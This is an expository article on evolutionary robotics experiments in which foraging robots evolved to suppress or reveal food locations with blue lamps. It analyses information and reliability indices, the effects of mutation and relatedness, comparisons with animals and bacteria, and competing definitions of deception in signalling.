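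Some time steps lower the index however well the light marks the food later. Robots start each trial at random positions, so for the first few seconds there is usually no crowd at the food to see. The index also includes moments when a robot sees no blue light, which a later version, the reliability index, leaves out. But the original index stops counting once a robot has reached the food, so it misses any help that blue light gives robots in finding their way back after others push them away.

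### Predictability and truth

The information index does not depend on which proportion belongs to which quarter. If the example were reversed, with the food in the brightest quarter 10% of the time and in the dimmest 48%, blue light would tend to point away from the food, but the index would still be 0.12 because the sum contains the same four numbers. If the food were always in the dimmest quarter, the index would be 1, the same as if the light always pointed at the food. Mitri's thesis notes that the index reaches its maximum when any one of the four proportions equals 1.

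The index therefore measures how predictable the relation between blue light and food is, not whether the light is true or misleading. Light that always points away from the food is as useful as light that points towards it, provided that robots avoid blue. The clones that lit up at the poison used a code of this kind. A measure that gave credit only for light in the direction of the food would have scored their warnings at zero or below.

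The index does not distinguish light that helps a robot from light that misleads it, because that depends on how the robot responds. Robots attracted to blue would do badly with light that reliably pointed away from the food, yet that light would score as highly informative. Telling the two cases apart requires the four proportions themselves, or separate measurements of where robots light up and how others react.

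In the random-light experiment, the light almost certainly gave robots information about where the food was. It was denser at the food than elsewhere, and robots evolved to approach it, which would have been unlikely if it had usually led them the wrong way.

A later control experiment is harder to interpret. In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010) evolved robots that could not see blue light. Their genomes controlled their lamps as usual, but since no robot could react to the light, selection did not favour one way of flashing over another. Among unrelated robots, the blind populations' light scored higher on the reliability index than that of populations that could see it. The researchers explain that the blind robots' lamps inadvertently provided some information about the food.

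This control removes the artificial setting of 0.5 and leaves the lamps to chance mutations, so it is a useful second test of the idea. But the reliability index uses the same formula, so it still can't distinguish light that points to the food from light that points away from it. A blind population whose lamps happened to go dark at the food could also have scored above zero. The index alone therefore cannot confirm the researchers' reading, but the density calculation makes it the more likely one for most populations, because even occasional flashes from a crowd at the food outweigh a lot of light elsewhere.

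## Suppression of light near the food

In their main experiment, Mitri and colleagues repeated the random-light runs but let each robot's genome control its lamp. The robots were still unrelated and still competed individually, as in the 2007 treatment that had produced the puzzling attraction to blue light. Because light at the food attracts competitors, the researchers expected selection to favour robots that kept their lamps off there. Selection did favour these robots, but after 500 generations robots could still use blue light to find the food, and much of the paper is about why.

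### The time course

The evolving lamps started out much like the random ones. Random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so robots had their lamps on about half the time, and in the first three generations this rate did not differ measurably from 0.5 in any part of the arena. As before, once robots crowded around the food, their blue light showed where it was.

| Generation | Change across the 20 replicates |
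|---|---|
| 16 | The information index peaks at 0.12 |
| 22 | The index drops below its level in the random-light experiment and stays there |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light stops rising and starts to decline |
| 46 | The steep fall in the index ends |
| 52 | From here on, robots light up less near the food than near the poison or elsewhere |
| 500 | The index is still above zero, and blue light still attracts robots |

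Between generations 16 and 46, the index fell almost without interruption (rank correlation with time −0.997). Over the same period, robots lit up less often everywhere, with the largest decrease near the food. The index finished its steep fall before robots consistently lit up less often near the food than in the rest of the arena. A mutation that turns a robot's light off everywhere hides the food as well as one that turns it off only near the food. Some of the early fall probably came from this general decrease, because the index includes time steps at which a robot sees no blue light.

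Attraction to blue light kept rising for 20 generations after the index peaked. This delay makes sense because light can still be worth following after it becomes a worse guide. The attraction declined from generation 36 to 200, whereas in the random-light experiment it kept growing. Its average from generation 36 onwards was 0.06, or six more approaches than retreats in every hundred tests, compared with 0.2 for robots whose companions flashed at random. The remaining attraction was weak but consistent, with at least 18 of the 20 replicates attracted to blue light in each of those generations.

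### Why the attraction lasted

An attraction that persists to generation 500 must still have brought some benefit, because mutation would otherwise have removed it fairly quickly. At the normal mutation rate, a preference that selection no longer supports loses about 2% of its strength in each generation, so about 13% would remain after 100 generations and almost nothing after 300. In 2007, Floreano and colleagues instead treated the attraction as a leftover from the time when robots flashed at random.

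Crowding near the food may explain the benefit of approaching blue light. By the end, robots near the food lit up about 12% of the time. If eight of the ten robots feed at this rate while the other two keep their lamps on constantly elsewhere, blue light is still about 19 times denser at the food. With four robots feeding and six elsewhere, it is about three times denser. Blue light is denser away from the food only when a single robot is feeding. Robots that approached blue light would therefore often have gone to the wrong place at the start of a trial, when few robots had found the food, and done better later.

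This changes the account Floreano and colleagues gave in 2007. The attraction probably began as a response to random light, as they proposed, but it lasted because suppression was incomplete. They had also found that it was still declining over the last 200 generations, so the level may not have been perfectly steady.

### The feedback loop

Nothing in the controller prevented complete suppression, and most robots did evolve to stay dark at the food. Mitri and colleagues explain the remaining light by a loop between the lamps and the response to them:

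1. Crowding at the food makes blue light a useful guide, so selection favours robots that approach it.
2. When many robots approach blue light, a robot that lights up at the food loses points to the newcomers. Selection then favours robots that stay dark there.
3. As more robots stay dark, blue light becomes a poorer guide. Selection for approaching it weakens, and the average attraction declines.
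4. Once robots respond only weakly, a lit lamp at the food attracts few competitors. Lit and dark robots earn nearly the same scores, so selection removes few of the lit ones.
5. Mutation keeps producing robots that light up at the food. As they accumulate, blue light becomes more useful again, attraction rises, and selection against lit robots strengthens.

The system stabilizes when selection removes lit robots as fast as mutation produces them. According to the paper, the information reached a stable level after roughly 50 to 100 generations.

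In the example of five feeding robots, a signaller lost 10 points by attracting a sixth. If robots have become so indifferent to the light that this happens in only one trial out of ten, the average loss is one point per trial. A robot that starts one second closer to the food gains 20 points, so luck in the starting positions would easily outweigh such a loss in determining which robots are selected.

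In an interview for *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution*, Mitri said that evolutionary processes "do not necessarily lead to 'optimal' solutions", and gave complete suppression as the optimum that the robots failed to reach. Complete suppression would have been best for a feeding robot if its companions still followed blue light. But once they hardly follow it, the robot gains little by switching its lamp off.

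### Evidence from selection pressure

Selection against lighting up near the food should be strong when robots are strongly attracted to blue light and weak when they are not, and this link in the loop can be measured directly. In an appendix to her thesis, Mitri explains that she measured this selection pressure separately for each replicate and generation. She ranked the 1,000 robots by how often they lit up near the food and by performance, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If the robots that light up most near the food tend to perform worst, selection is acting against lighting up there.

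Across the generations, selection pressure was only weakly correlated with attraction. The correlation averaged 0.13 (standard deviation 0.13) across the 20 replicates and was statistically significant in 11 of them. A correlation of 0.13 means that attraction accounts for less than 2% of the variation in selection pressure. In several replicates, the two can hardly have been related.

Part of the weakness may come from the measurement. The selection pressures were small, and Mitri plots their averages on a scale of hundredths. A correlation calculated from 1,000 robots varies by about 0.03 through chance, so much of the movement from one generation to the next was probably noise. That noise would make even a close relation look weaker. The average of 0.13 is more than four standard errors above zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

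It is less clear that attraction caused the changes in selection pressure. Attraction, selection pressure and the robots' skill at finding food all changed as the robots evolved. A more crowded food disc makes each additional competitor more harmful, which could raise selection pressure even if robots had not become more attracted to blue. Neighbouring generations also resemble one another, so 500 generations provide much less evidence than 500 independent observations would, and some of the 11 significant results may be significant only because of this.

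The later experiment with robots that could not see blue light provides better evidence that selection against the light depends on other robots reacting to it. Unrelated robots suppressed less information when they could not respond to the light. However, the experiment only compared a response with no response, so it did not test the small changes in response on which the equilibrium depends.

### Lowering the mutation rate

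If mutation keeps restoring lit robots, a lower mutation rate should leave fewer of them. Mitri and colleagues tested this by lowering the mutation and crossover rates 100-fold. They made the change at generation 250 because populations with low rates from the start lacked the diversity to evolve good foraging. The runs continued to generation 500.

The published mutation rates differ. The paper gives a rate of 0.001 per locus instead of the normal 0.1, while Mitri's thesis gives 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The paper's description of its methods gives the normal rate as 0.01 per bit, as does Yong. The paper and the thesis may describe the same experiment, with the paper giving rates per gene and the thesis per bit, though both use the word "locus" and neither explains the difference. If each bit of an eight-bit gene flips with a probability of 0.01, the chance that at least one flips is about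 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. The same calculation for the low rate gives 0.0008, or roughly 0.001. At 0.0001 per bit, only about one new genome in 38 carries any mutation.

With less mutation, the robots lit up near the food at an average rate of 0.08 over the last ten generations, compared with 0.12 at the normal mutation rate. This decrease of a third was statistically significant (p < 0.001), so mutation helped keep the robots' lamps on near the food.

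At first sight, a decrease of only a third also supports the claim that selection against lighting up near the food weakens as fewer robots do it. As a simple example, suppose that a single bit determines whether a robot lights up at the food, and that lighting up there reduces its number of offspring by 7%. With a mutation rate of 0.01, about 12% of robots would light up. If the mutation rate fell 100-fold and the disadvantage stayed at 7%, the proportion would drop to about 0.14%, or 0.0014, well before the 250 generations were over. The average of 0.08 is far higher, as one would expect if lighting up were hardly a disadvantage when few robots do it.

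But the average rate of 0.08 is misleading. Its standard deviation across the 20 replicates is 0.24, compared with 0.1 at the normal mutation rate. Since rates cannot be negative, this much spread around so low an average is possible only if robots in one or two replicates lit up most of the time at the food and those in the others hardly ever did. If the published figures are correct, most populations were much closer to full suppression than a rate of 0.08. The one or two exceptions may have stayed bright because mutants that go dark had become rare. The test therefore strongly supports the role of mutation, but it gives much less support to the weakening of selection.

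The lower mutation rate did not measurably change either the information index (p = 0.48) or the attraction to blue light (p = 0.36). Mitri and colleagues explain this by an improvement in foraging. With fewer mutations damaging good controllers, more robots gathered at the food. Their concentration there rose from 0.83 to 0.91, so the concentration elsewhere fell by nearly half, from 0.17 to 0.09. If we multiply the concentration at the food by the rate of lighting up there, then divide by the concentration elsewhere, we get 0.59 at the normal mutation rate and 0.81 at the low one. If robots elsewhere lit up as often as before, the food would have stood out at least as clearly, even though robots near it lit up less often.

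The explanation can therefore account for the size of the result on average, but the calculation is less certain for a typical replicate, where the lamps at the food may have been almost completely dark. With 20 replicates per group, a moderate change in the index could also have gone undetected. Because the index measures predictability in any direction, a population that was dark at the food disc and bright around it could have kept its score even if its light had begun to indicate that food was elsewhere.

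### Variation among robots

The robots varied widely in how often they lit up near the food, around an average rate of 0.12. The researchers examined every robot in the last ten generations of all 20 replicates, 200,000 robots in total. Of these, 61.5% never lit up near the food, 27.3% did so at least once but no more than half the time, and 11.2% did so more than half the time.

Most of this variation lay within populations. The standard deviation was 0.28 among individual robots but 0.1 among the averages of the replicates, so differences between replicates account for only about an eighth of the total variance. This helps explain how the light could remain informative when most robots stayed dark. If robots were assigned to colonies at random, about 70% of colonies would include at least one of the frequent emitters, and a single bright robot at the food can guide others there.

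The robots also differed in their response to blue light. The average score was 0.05, but 32.6% of robots had a negative score, meaning that blue light repelled them, and 36.1% scored more than twice the average. Some of this variation was due to chance. Over the 100 trials each robot received, the scores of robots moving in random directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, enough to give a negative score to more than a fifth of robots whose real attraction equalled the average. But the observed standard deviation was 0.16, more than twice what chance would produce, so the robots must really have differed in their response.

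In a colony where most robots avoid blue light, a robot benefits from emitting it near the food because the light keeps competitors away. New colonies form at random in every generation, so emitting light might harm a robot's descendants in one colony and help them in the next. Robots still approached blue on average, so selection favored staying dark overall. But the mixed responses would have made that selection weaker and less consistent, which would have helped robots that emitted light to persist.

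Mitri and colleagues connect the variation to a standard prediction of evolutionary theory, that traits should vary more within a population when selection on them is weak. Studies of living organisms had failed to confirm this, possibly because they estimated the strength of selection only indirectly. In the robots, responses to blue light varied more when lamps could evolve (average standard deviation within populations 0.15) than when they flashed at random (0.13). The two experiments differed only in the control of the lamp, so the comparison is fair. The difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but small, and most of the variation was present even when the light was highly informative.

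### Comparisons with animals

Mitri and colleagues illustrate how selection might act on a cue with the example of birds that share a roost and hide the location of a food source from one another, but the research they cite is about ravens that hide food and raid one another's stores. In *Observational learning and the raiding of food caches in ravens, Corvus corax*, Bugnyar and Kotrschal report that captive ravens needed to see a store being made to find and raid it, and that birds with food to hide withdrew from other ravens. This is evidence that animals conceal food from competitors. But the ravens were responding to the presence of others, whereas the robots' suppression came from selection over many generations. The study doesn't show that ravens ever revealed their food inadvertently and then evolved to stop.

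A closer parallel is an animal that stays silent after finding food. *Manipulation without mind-reading* (Laidre, 2006), which Mitri cites, examined how mandrills, large African monkeys, suppress and leak information when they discover food. Laidre distinguishes manipulation, which benefits the manipulator and may harm others, from mind-reading, the ability to attribute beliefs to others. The robots fit this distinction well, since they suppressed information with a network that could not represent another robot's beliefs. However, an animal produces a food call in addition to feeding, while the robots' lamps originally flashed at random, before anything had evolved to use them.

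The example of a small rodent on the forest floor at night is closer in this respect. Its rustling is a cue, like that of Laidre and Johnstone's mouse, and natural selection could favour quieter movement or routes that avoid noisy ground. Mitri and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment. It also shows a different obstacle to suppression, because a rodent physically cannot move in complete silence, however strongly selection favours it, whereas a robot could leave its lamp off.

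The boldest comparison is with moths. Many moths that rest on tree trunks by day have camouflage that varies greatly within a species, and Mitri and colleagues write that explanations "have remained elusive". They suggest that weak selection like that found in the robots might explain the variation. When prey become hard to see, predators may put less effort into finding them, which would weaken selection for better camouflage.

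A rival explanation already had direct experimental support from a study that they cite only as an example of variation. Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, trained blue jays to hunt for digital moths on computer screens. A jay received a food pellet for pecking a moth, and moths that were hard to detect had a better chance of reproducing. In three separate runs from the same ancestors, populations of 200 moths evolved this way for 100 generations. The moths became harder to find, and a measure of their diversity rose from 0.27 to 0.53.

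The jays tended to overlook a well-camouflaged moth that looked unlike the last one they had found, so an unusual pattern was itself an advantage, and selection actively produced variety. To separate this effect from selection for camouflage, Bond and Kamil ran control populations in which a moth's chance of reproducing depended on how well hidden it was, but not on how common its pattern was. All three populations hunted by jays ended up more diverse than these controls. Two of the three were even more diverse than populations under no selection, which weak selection cannot explain.

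A rare moth can spread because jays miss it, but lit robots do not benefit from rarity in this way. When few robots light up at the food, a lit robot loses less than it otherwise would, but it usually gains nothing over a dark one. Mutation has to keep replacing the lit robots that selection removes. Both the advantage of rarity and weak selection offset by mutation could operate in wild moths, but the robot experiment provides no evidence that the second does.

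Mitri extends the argument beyond communication to animal societies that punish cheats. When effective policing makes cheating rare, policing brings little benefit, so selection for it weakens and cheating can return. She predicts that cheating and policing should both persist at low levels and vary considerably between individuals. Earlier mathematical models had produced stable mixtures of the two when mutation supplied new variation, but she leaves the prediction about real societies for others to test.

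Mitri was careful about such comparisons when the paper appeared, saying in the same interview, "We do not claim that our robots are the same as any animals." She presented them as a source of ideas for biologists to test. Three years later, in their review of robot models, Mitri and colleagues wrote more confidently that the experiment had provided an explanation for why animal communication varies. They also acknowledged that researchers had tested hardly any of the hypotheses from robot models in living organisms.

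## Signal reliability at five levels of relatedness

In the experiments described so far, each colony consisted entirely of clones or entirely of unrelated robots. Many animals live in groups that mix close relatives and strangers. In a study that appeared in print in 2011, Mitri and colleagues added three intermediate levels of relatedness and measured how far robots could rely on each other's light at all five levels.

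### Reliability at the receiver

Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, define a signal as reliable if some feature of it correlates consistently with an attribute of the sender or its environment, and if receivers benefit from knowing about that attribute. This definition does not depend on how often the sender signals. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast signals more often than one that goes off only in a fire, but it is less reliable.

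Biologists have nevertheless often used frequency as a stand-in for reliability, because counting an animal's calls is much easier than finding out what another animal learns from them. With robots, researchers can read the receiver's camera directly. Mitri and colleagues did this to calculate a reliability index, which applies the formula of the information index to the same four quarters of the camera image, except that it leaves out every time step in which the searching robot sees no blue light.

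In the earlier example, the food is in the brightest quarter 70% of the time and in each of the others 10%. If these figures describe only the moments when a robot sees blue light, the reliability index is 0.32. That index stays the same if the robot sees no blue light for half of its search. But if these dark moments count equally towards all four ranks, the food lies in the top-ranked quarter only 47.5% of the time over the whole search. The information index is then 0.08, which is lower because it also reflects how often the robot sees the light.

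Among the clones in Mitri's thesis, the mean information index was 0.16, much lower than the mean reliability index of 0.36. If robots dimmed their lamps equally everywhere, the information index would fall much more than the reliability index. A low reliability index therefore suggests that the robots have changed where they shine, not just how much.

The index measures the correlation between light and food, whether positive or negative. It covers only the first of Searcy and Nowicki's conditions, because it does not show whether robots benefit from the correlation. To test that, the researchers compared the index with performance.

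### Mixing clones

Each of the 100 colonies had eight robots instead of ten, for a population of 800. Only six robots could feed at once. According to Mitri's thesis, the food and poison sources had a radius of 8 cm instead of 10 cm, which explains the tighter limit. Selection acted on individuals at every level of relatedness, and the parents of the next generation came from the best 160 robots. Colony-level selection would have made the effect of relatedness harder to see. The researchers ran 30 replicates of 500 generations at each of the five levels.

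The researchers set relatedness by mixing clones in different proportions. A colony of eight robots has 8 × 7 = 56 pairings of a sender with a receiver, and relatedness is the fraction of these pairings in which the two are clones. In a colony made up of two groups of three clones and one group of two, each robot in the groups of three has two clones among the other seven robots, and each robot in the group of two has one. This gives 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14 pairings of clones out of 56, or a relatedness of 0.25.

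| Mix of clones | Pairings between clones | Relatedness | Different genomes in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight different robots | 0 of 56 | 0 | 800 |
| 3:3:2 | 3×2 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 14 of 56 | 0.25 | 300 |
| 1:1:6 | 0 + 0 + 6×5 = 30 of 56 | 0.54 | 300 |
| 1:7 | 0 + 7×6 = 42 of 56 | 0.75 | 200 |
| Eight clones | 8×7 = 56 of 56 | 1 | 100 |

Mitri chose colonies of eight robots because they allow nearly even steps in relatedness between 0 and 1. With ten robots, no mix gives a relatedness between 0.64 and 0.80. Eight robots cannot produce exactly 0.5, so Mitri used 0.54, one of the two nearest available values. The other was 0.46, from a 5:3 mix.

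These values are averages, and relatedness can differ widely within a colony. In a 1:7 mix, one robot is unrelated to the others, while each of the other seven has a relatedness of 6/7, or 0.86, to the rest of the colony. Mitri and colleagues argue that only the average should matter, since robots cannot direct their light at particular companions. This would be strictly true if every robot that followed a light had the same effect on those already feeding. Later arrivals probably do more harm, so two mixes with the same average might not evolve in exactly the same way, but the order of the five levels is not in doubt.

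### More relatedness, more reliable light

Signal reliability rose with relatedness across the 150 populations (correlation 0.58), as did performance (0.64). Reliability and performance correlated more strongly with each other (0.84). All three correlations were significant (p < 0.001).

A correlation of 0.58 means relatedness accounts for about a third of the variation in reliability. Populations with the same mix of clones still differed considerably, possibly because chance events early in their evolution also affected reliability.

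Performance increased significantly between relatedness 0 and 0.75 but did not differ significantly between 0.75 and 1 (p = 0.89). One unrelated robot among seven clones apparently did little damage to the colony's communication. If selection already favours robots that emit light at the food when relatedness is 0.75, raising relatedness to 1 strengthens that selection without necessarily changing what the robots do.

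The reason for the gradual rise at lower levels is less obvious. Mitri and colleagues explain that a signalling robot's benefit to copies of its own genome grows in proportion to relatedness. But Hamilton's rule on its own predicts an abrupt switch, like the one Waibel and colleagues observed with fixed costs and benefits. In the light experiment, costs and benefits were not fixed, so different populations may have passed the threshold at different levels of relatedness. The average over 30 populations would then rise gradually even if each one switched abruptly.

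As relatedness increased, the robots also had their lamps on more often near the food (correlation 0.46) and less often near the poison (−0.49) and in the rest of the arena (−0.36). Highly related robots lit up more often at the food than anywhere else. The poison code that some clones had used in 2007 thus became less common as relatedness rose. This fits the earlier finding that clones selected as individuals used that code only weakly and sometimes abandoned it.

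### Robots that could not see blue

Relatedness might have improved performance in ways that didn't involve light. For example, the number of different genomes in a population fell from 800 to 100 as relatedness rose, which could affect how efficiently selection worked. To check, Mitri and colleagues ran the control mentioned earlier at all five levels of relatedness. In that control, the lamps evolved but no robot could see blue light.

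Among these blind robots, relatedness was not significantly correlated with performance (r = 0.12, p = 0.15). The test may have missed a weak effect, but a correlation of 0.12 would account for less than 2% of the variation, compared with about 40% when robots could see the light. The blind populations had the same mixes of clones, so the number of genomes cannot explain much of the original result.

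At relatedness 0, the blind robots outperformed those that could see blue light (p < 0.001). The blind robots' light also scored higher on the reliability index. The difference in performance needs explaining, because robots that can see blue light could in principle evolve to ignore it and do as well as blind ones.

Mitri's thesis attributes the lower performance of colonies with working lamps to a few robots that responded very strongly to blue light. This explanation is based on the earlier colonies of ten unrelated robots. Robots with a mild attraction to blue performed best, averaging 0.29, and 97.7% of all robots had responses for which performance was not significantly lower. The remaining 2.3% approached or avoided blue light so strongly that they averaged only 0.01.

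These robots can account for only part of the 4.7% drop in performance caused by working lamps. If 2.3% of robots each lose 0.28, the population's average falls by about 0.006, or 2%. The rest may come from ordinary robots that sometimes follow a light to the wrong place. Their losses, which blind robots also avoid, may be too small to be significant at any one level of response.

### Why counting flashes misleads

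Relatedness changed where robots lit up but had no significant effect on how often they did so overall (correlation 0.1, p = 0.24). The increase in light at the food roughly offset the decrease elsewhere, so counting flashes alone would not have revealed the change in reliability.

Frequency was also a poor guide to performance among populations with the same relatedness.

| Relatedness | Frequency of light and performance | Reliability index and performance |
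|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.49 | Not significant (−0.2) |
| 0.25 | Not significant | Above 0.6 |
| 0.54 | Not significant | Above 0.6 |
| 0.75 | Not significant | Above 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.88 | Above 0.6 |

Among unrelated robots, populations that lit up more performed worse, while among clones, populations that lit up more performed much better. The amount of flashing therefore can't be used to judge a population's performance without knowing how related its robots are.

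Part of this reversal would occur even if light had no effect on foraging. Suppose clones have their lamps on 90% of the time at the food and 10% of the time elsewhere. If they forage better and spend 45% of a trial at the food instead of 30%, the share of the trial with their lamps on rises from 34% to 46%. If unrelated robots light up 10% of the time at the food and 50% elsewhere, the same improvement in foraging lowers their share from 38% to 32%. Better foraging would therefore increase lighting in clones and reduce it in unrelated robots, so the correlation of 0.88 does not by itself show that more signalling helped the clones.

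This problem affects the reliability index less, because the index stops counting when a robot reaches the food. It still has some effect, since skilled foragers crowd more densely around the food and make it easier to recognise from a distance. Some of the association between reliability and performance probably arises because good foraging makes the light more reliable.

The statistical case against counting is also weaker than the table suggests. When Mitri and colleagues compared the two sets of correlations directly, the reliability index did significantly better only at relatedness 0.54 and 0.75. The correlation for frequency at 0.54 was significant (−0.53) in Mitri's thesis, which used 20 replicates per level, but not in the published experiment, which used 30. The reversal between unrelated robots and clones appears in both versions and is the strongest evidence that frequency can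 mislead.

The researchers point to a similar reversal in animals. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed groups, while ground squirrels are more likely to give alarm calls when they live among relatives. Biologists have interpreted both trends as signs of more reliable signalling. Loud begging takes food from nest-mates, so relatedness should make a chick quieter. An alarm call mainly protects others, so relatedness should make a squirrel call more.

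The evidence from begging is disputed, however. A comparison of bird species had concluded that chicks beg more honestly when this saves their parents' resources for future siblings, but Bebbington and Kingma (2017) argued in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* that evidence for this effect was still missing. Their criticism concerns differences between species, not the barn swallow experiment, but it leaves the wider claim about kinship and honest begging unsettled.

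### When light has a price

Robots lost no points for using their lamps in the main experiment, so unhelpful flashing could persist if it did no harm. This might explain why frequency was such a poor guide. Mitri and colleagues tested this by deducting 0.04 points for every time step a robot's lamp was on. A robot that kept its lamp on throughout a one-minute trial lost 48 points, as much as it could earn in 2.4 seconds at the food. The researchers added these points back before comparing foraging ability, so that the deduction would not lower the scores of populations that signalled more.

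Relatedness, reliability and performance were associated in much the same way as before, but signalling frequency became more informative. More closely related robots now lit up more often overall (correlation 0.48). Within each level of relatedness, frequency correlated positively with performance at 0.54, 0.75 and 1 (all above 0.69) and negatively at 0 (−0.37) and 0.25 (−0.45). This is probably because even a small penalty for lighting up removes signals that bring no benefit, so most of those that remain help the sender or its clones.

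Mitri and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the reliability index correlated positively with performance whether or not light was costly. At relatedness 0.25, the correlation with costly light was −0.35 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). The index also did significantly better than signal frequency only at relatedness 0. Counting signals may therefore work reasonably well when signalling is costly and the animals are close relatives. The researchers reply that many natural signals cost very little, which would make the free-light experiment more relevant to those species.

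Experiments with bacteria test the effect of relatedness in living organisms. Cells of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* release a signal molecule and respond to it by producing enzymes that digest food for the whole group, so a cell can benefit from its neighbours' enzymes without making its own. In *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown* (2015), Popat, Pollitt and colleagues founded groups of these bacteria from one, two or ten clones and let them grow for a day. They then pooled the groups and picked new founders, so fast-growing groups contributed more of them. After 20 rounds, or about 120 bacterial generations, signalling had increased in groups founded by one clone and decreased in groups founded by ten. The bacteria from low-relatedness groups also responded less to the signal.

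An earlier theory had instead predicted that signalling would peak at intermediate relatedness, where a cell would gain by signalling strongly to make others produce enzymes while producing few itself. Popat and colleagues found no sign of this. They suggest that signal and response cannot easily evolve apart, because a cell that detects the signal also produces more of it. The robots had no such link, since separate weights controlled their lamps and their tracks. The bacterial result is good evidence that relatedness supports honest signalling in a very different system, but it does not confirm the robots' strategy of moving their light from one place to another.

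### Relatives without recognition

The robots could not tell clones from strangers, and the experimenters set how many of each a robot would meet. According to *Microbial Communication, Cooperation and Cheating*, help in nature can reach relatives either because individuals recognise their kin or because relatives stay close together. The robot colonies imitated the second mechanism.

The result could change considerably if robots could recognize their clones. A robot could then light up only when its clones were nearby, so even a colony with low average relatedness might contain signals that are reliable for some of its members. Average relatedness would no longer be enough to predict what evolves.

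Cooperation can also survive at lower relatedness if individuals adjust to the behaviour of those around them. In *Quorum sensing protects bacterial co-operation from exploitation by cheats*, Allen, McNally and colleagues (2016) found that *P. aeruginosa* produces more shared enzymes when more of its neighbours respond to the quorum-sensing signal. The robots' wiring allows only a crude version of this rule. A positive weight from the blue inputs to the lamp would make a robot shine when others shine, but the robot could not tell whether they were at the food.

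The arena had only one source of food, so the brightest crowd was usually worth joining if there was still room. Mitri suggests that with several patches, robots would do better to look for a moderate crowd, where there was food but less competition. The reliability index would also need to change, since a light could score highly for pointing accurately to a full patch, even though a robot that followed it could not feed there.

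## Whether the robots deceived one another

In 2007, Floreano and colleagues reported that unrelated robots competing as individuals had evolved "deceptive communication strategies". Two years later, Mitri wrote in her thesis that such robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" and had concealed information instead. Both accounts describe the same behaviour. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "deceive" and partly about why unrelated robots scored lower with working lamps than with disabled ones, which neither account fully explains.

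### Competing definitions

Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, define deception by its effects. Deception occurs when a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not the case. For example, a bird deceives its neighbours if it gives an alarm call when no predator is near and they flee, leaving it their food. An observer can infer what the call means to the neighbours from their response and from the fact that birds usually call when there is a predator.

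Deception differs from error in that the signaller benefits. A bird that gives an alarm call after mistaking a falling branch for a hawk scares its neighbours away, but if it gains nothing from this, the call is unreliable but not deceptive. Biologists call deception defined by its benefit to the signaller "functional" because it requires no particular mental state. As Searcy and Nowicki point out, a false alarm should have the same advantages and disadvantages whether or not the caller can form an intention.

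According to *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017), the standard view of human deception is that one person deceives another only if they intend the other to acquire a false belief. The robots don't meet this condition, since nothing in a controller with 33 fixed weights is plausibly an intention or a belief. Fireflies of the genus *Photuris* presumably don't meet it either. The females imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte think it obvious that these fireflies deceive, so they reject definitions that depend on intentions.

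They write that most biological definitions of deception have three parts: the signal carries false information, the sender benefits, and the receiver does worse. They count the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper among those who hold a version of this view. Like Mitri, Maynard Smith and Harper define signals by how they evolved, not by whether they are true. But in *Animal Signals* (2003), they argue that most signals are reliable, since receivers would otherwise ignore them.

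The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the idea of false information more precise. He measures the information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q by how much the signal changes the probability of that state:

I(m, q) = log₂(P(q given m) / P(q))

In the earlier example, the light raises the probability that the food is in the brightest quarter of a robot's view from 25% to 70%, so it carries log₂(0.70/0.25), or about 1.5 bits, of information about the food being there. A signal carries misinformation if it makes something untrue more probable, as the light does on the 30% of occasions when the food is in another quarter. Every imperfect signal sometimes carries misinformation, so Skyrms also requires that a deceptive signal systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

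Whether a receiver was harmed depends on what its result is compared with. In Artiga and Paternotte's reconstruction, Skyrms compares it with what the receiver would have gained from the best response to the true situation. By that standard, a robot is harmed whenever it misses the food because others hide it. Mitri uses a stricter standard, calling a signal deceptive if receivers end up worse off than if they had not perceived it, and merely unreliable if they end up worse off than with random signals. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" if receivers do better by assessing it than by ignoring it.

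| The receiver does worse than it would … | Verdict on the signal | Nearest comparison among the robots |
|---|---|---|
| if it knew the true situation | Harmful (Skyrms) | A robot that already knows where the food is |
| if signals were random | Unreliable (the thesis) | Unrelated robots whose lamps flash at random |
| if it did not perceive the signal | Deceptive (the thesis) | Robots with disabled lamps, or robots blind to blue |
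| if it ignored the signal | Not honest on average | Robots in the same colonies that do not respond to blue |

Under the definition in the glossary of Mitri's thesis, a deceptive signal must also have evolved *because* it harms receivers, so harm as a side effect is not enough.

### Silence, noise and falsehood

A robot's lamp can hide the food through silence, noise or falsehood. Silence is a dark lamp at the food, which gives a searching robot nothing to follow. Noise is light unrelated to where the food is. The food then lies in the brightest quarter of a robot's view 25% of the time, so following the light works no better than guessing. Falsehood is light that is regularly brighter away from the food, so a robot that follows it does worse than guessing.

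The robots remained attracted to blue light, which suggests that the combined light of an unrelated colony still weakly indicated, on average, where the food was. A claim of deception therefore has to be about either the dark lamps at the food or the lit lamps elsewhere, rather than the colony's light as a whole.

Biologists disagree about whether silence can count as deception. According to Searcy and Nowicki, Marc Hauser holds that an animal deceives others if it benefits from not signaling in a situation where animals typically signal. They doubt this. Suppose an animal calls when it finds more food than it can eat and stays silent when it finds less. Others would be better off if it always called, but its calls are still reliable and its silence breaks no convention.

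On Hauser's definition, staying dark at the food could have been deceptive only early on. In the first generations, lamps were on about half the time everywhere, so a robot that stayed dark at the food withheld a light that others typically showed there. Even then, the light was a cue and not yet a signal. By the last generations, most robots never lit up near the food, so staying dark had become typical. Artiga and Paternotte mention McWhirter's related claim that no behaviour can be deceptive in a uniform population.

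Artiga and Paternotte think deception does not require a signal. One of their examples is a cichlid fish from Lake Malawi that feigns death and attacks the scavengers that approach. On their account, a trait is deceptive if its function is to cause a misinformative state, whether or not the deceiver gains and the victim loses.

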